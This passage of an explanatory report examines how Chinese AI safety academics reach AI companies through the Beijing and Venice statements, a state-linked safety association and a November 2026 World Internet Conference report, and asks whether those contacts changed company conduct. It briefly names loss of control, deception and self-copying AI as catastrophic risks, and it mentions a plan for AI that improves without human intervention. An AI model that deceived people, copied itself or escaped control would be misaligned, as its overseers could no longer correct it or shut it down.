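Tsinghua also connects him with people who want to build stronger AI. In January 2026, one of its laboratories hosted a summit where he appeared with Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, and senior figures from Tencent and Moonshot. They discussed AI agents that could work on a task for weeks, according to The Standard's *AI trend shifts from simple chat to intelligent agents*. That September, researchers from leading universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a five-stage plan for AI that improves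 without human intervention, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). University contacts can therefore encourage a company to take risks as well as warn it about them.

**The International Dialogues on AI Safety** bring company leaders together with the academics most worried about AI risk. Zhang, Li Hang of ByteDance and Tian Tian, RealAI's chief executive, signed the Beijing statement alongside Yao, Zeng, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Huang. Tang signed the Venice statement, as did Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American lab Anthropic, though neither man could commit his employer by signing.

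The scientists also presented their proposals directly to business leaders. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, they discussed the red lines and existential risk with senior officials and chief executives. After the Shanghai talks, they met officials and senior executives from Chinese technology companies. The published accounts don't name the executives, so Liang or Wu may have heard the argument and rejected it, or may not have attended either meeting.

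Tang later went further than the Venice text by signing the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal published in September 2025 that asked governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. The appeal's *Individual Signatories* lists him among the initial signatories as the founder of Z.ai, not as a Tsinghua professor, which ties the company's reputation more closely to the demand. He signed less than ten months before announcing that Zhipu would pursue full self-training.

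**The China AI Safety and Development Association** gives the academics a more official platform. It is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and research bodies under the industry ministry, and it launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to represent China abroad. Its leading figures include Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Singer and colleagues found that its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. The core network they describe includes none of the six companies.

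When Singer and colleagues studied the association, it did not test models itself, though some of its members did, and it had no visible authority over companies. They thought the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Yao and Xue can therefore use the association to raise a danger with foreign governments, but not to stop Zhipu or Alibaba from releasing a model.

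*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference, links the safety academics with the most companies. Zeng led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. The contributors include Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Gong, as well as staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, whose leaders say little about catastrophe. Zhipu, DeepSeek and 01.AI are not listed. The absent companies include the one whose leaders say most about catastrophe.

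Zeng's writing group named "catastrophic and existential risks", including loss of control, deception and AI that copies itself, as one of five main areas of danger. It treated crime, false information and failures in critical systems as more pressing, because the conditions that could cause a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Where harm might be widespread and hard to reverse, the group recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping the ability to roll back or shut down a system.

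A company that publishes weights cannot follow the last of these recommendations. The group found that governments were poorly prepared for open models. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for data, supply chains and open-source AI. It asked for better detection of problems and clearer responsibility, but did not ask for a limit on publication.

The list of contributors includes people who only offered comments, and the text doesn't represent any institution's position. The list shows that some employees of Baidu, Alibaba and MiniMax have worked on a document that treats existential risk as a serious concern, but not that Li, Wu or Yan has read it.

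### Has contact changed a company's position?

None of the six companies is known to have credited a safety academic with changing its mind. If academics did change a company's mind, it was most likely Zhipu's, since its leaders have signed the academics' texts and its staff wrote a framework for open weights with Concordia AI. But neither Zhang nor Tang is known to have held a different view before these contacts. Tang, a colleague of the academics at Tsinghua, may have joined them because he already shared their concern.

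Baidu also had a personal connection. Zhang Ya-Qin was its president before he became a prominent voice on extreme risk, and its staff contributed to the report that Zeng led. Yet Li has not joined any of his former colleague's warnings, so a personal connection is evidently not enough.

MiniMax's recent conduct fits the academics' advice better than Yan's speeches do. About a month after the World Internet Conference report recommended tests before deployment, the company held back M4's weights for safety evaluations. The report may have influenced that decision, but MiniMax also had commercial reasons for the delay, and it could have copied Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3.

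The academics' influence on companies would be easier to see if a company had done something specific and costly after an academic asked for it. The Beijing statement's target for safety spending is such a request, but Zhipu, whose chief executive signed the statement, has never published a figure that would show whether it met the target.
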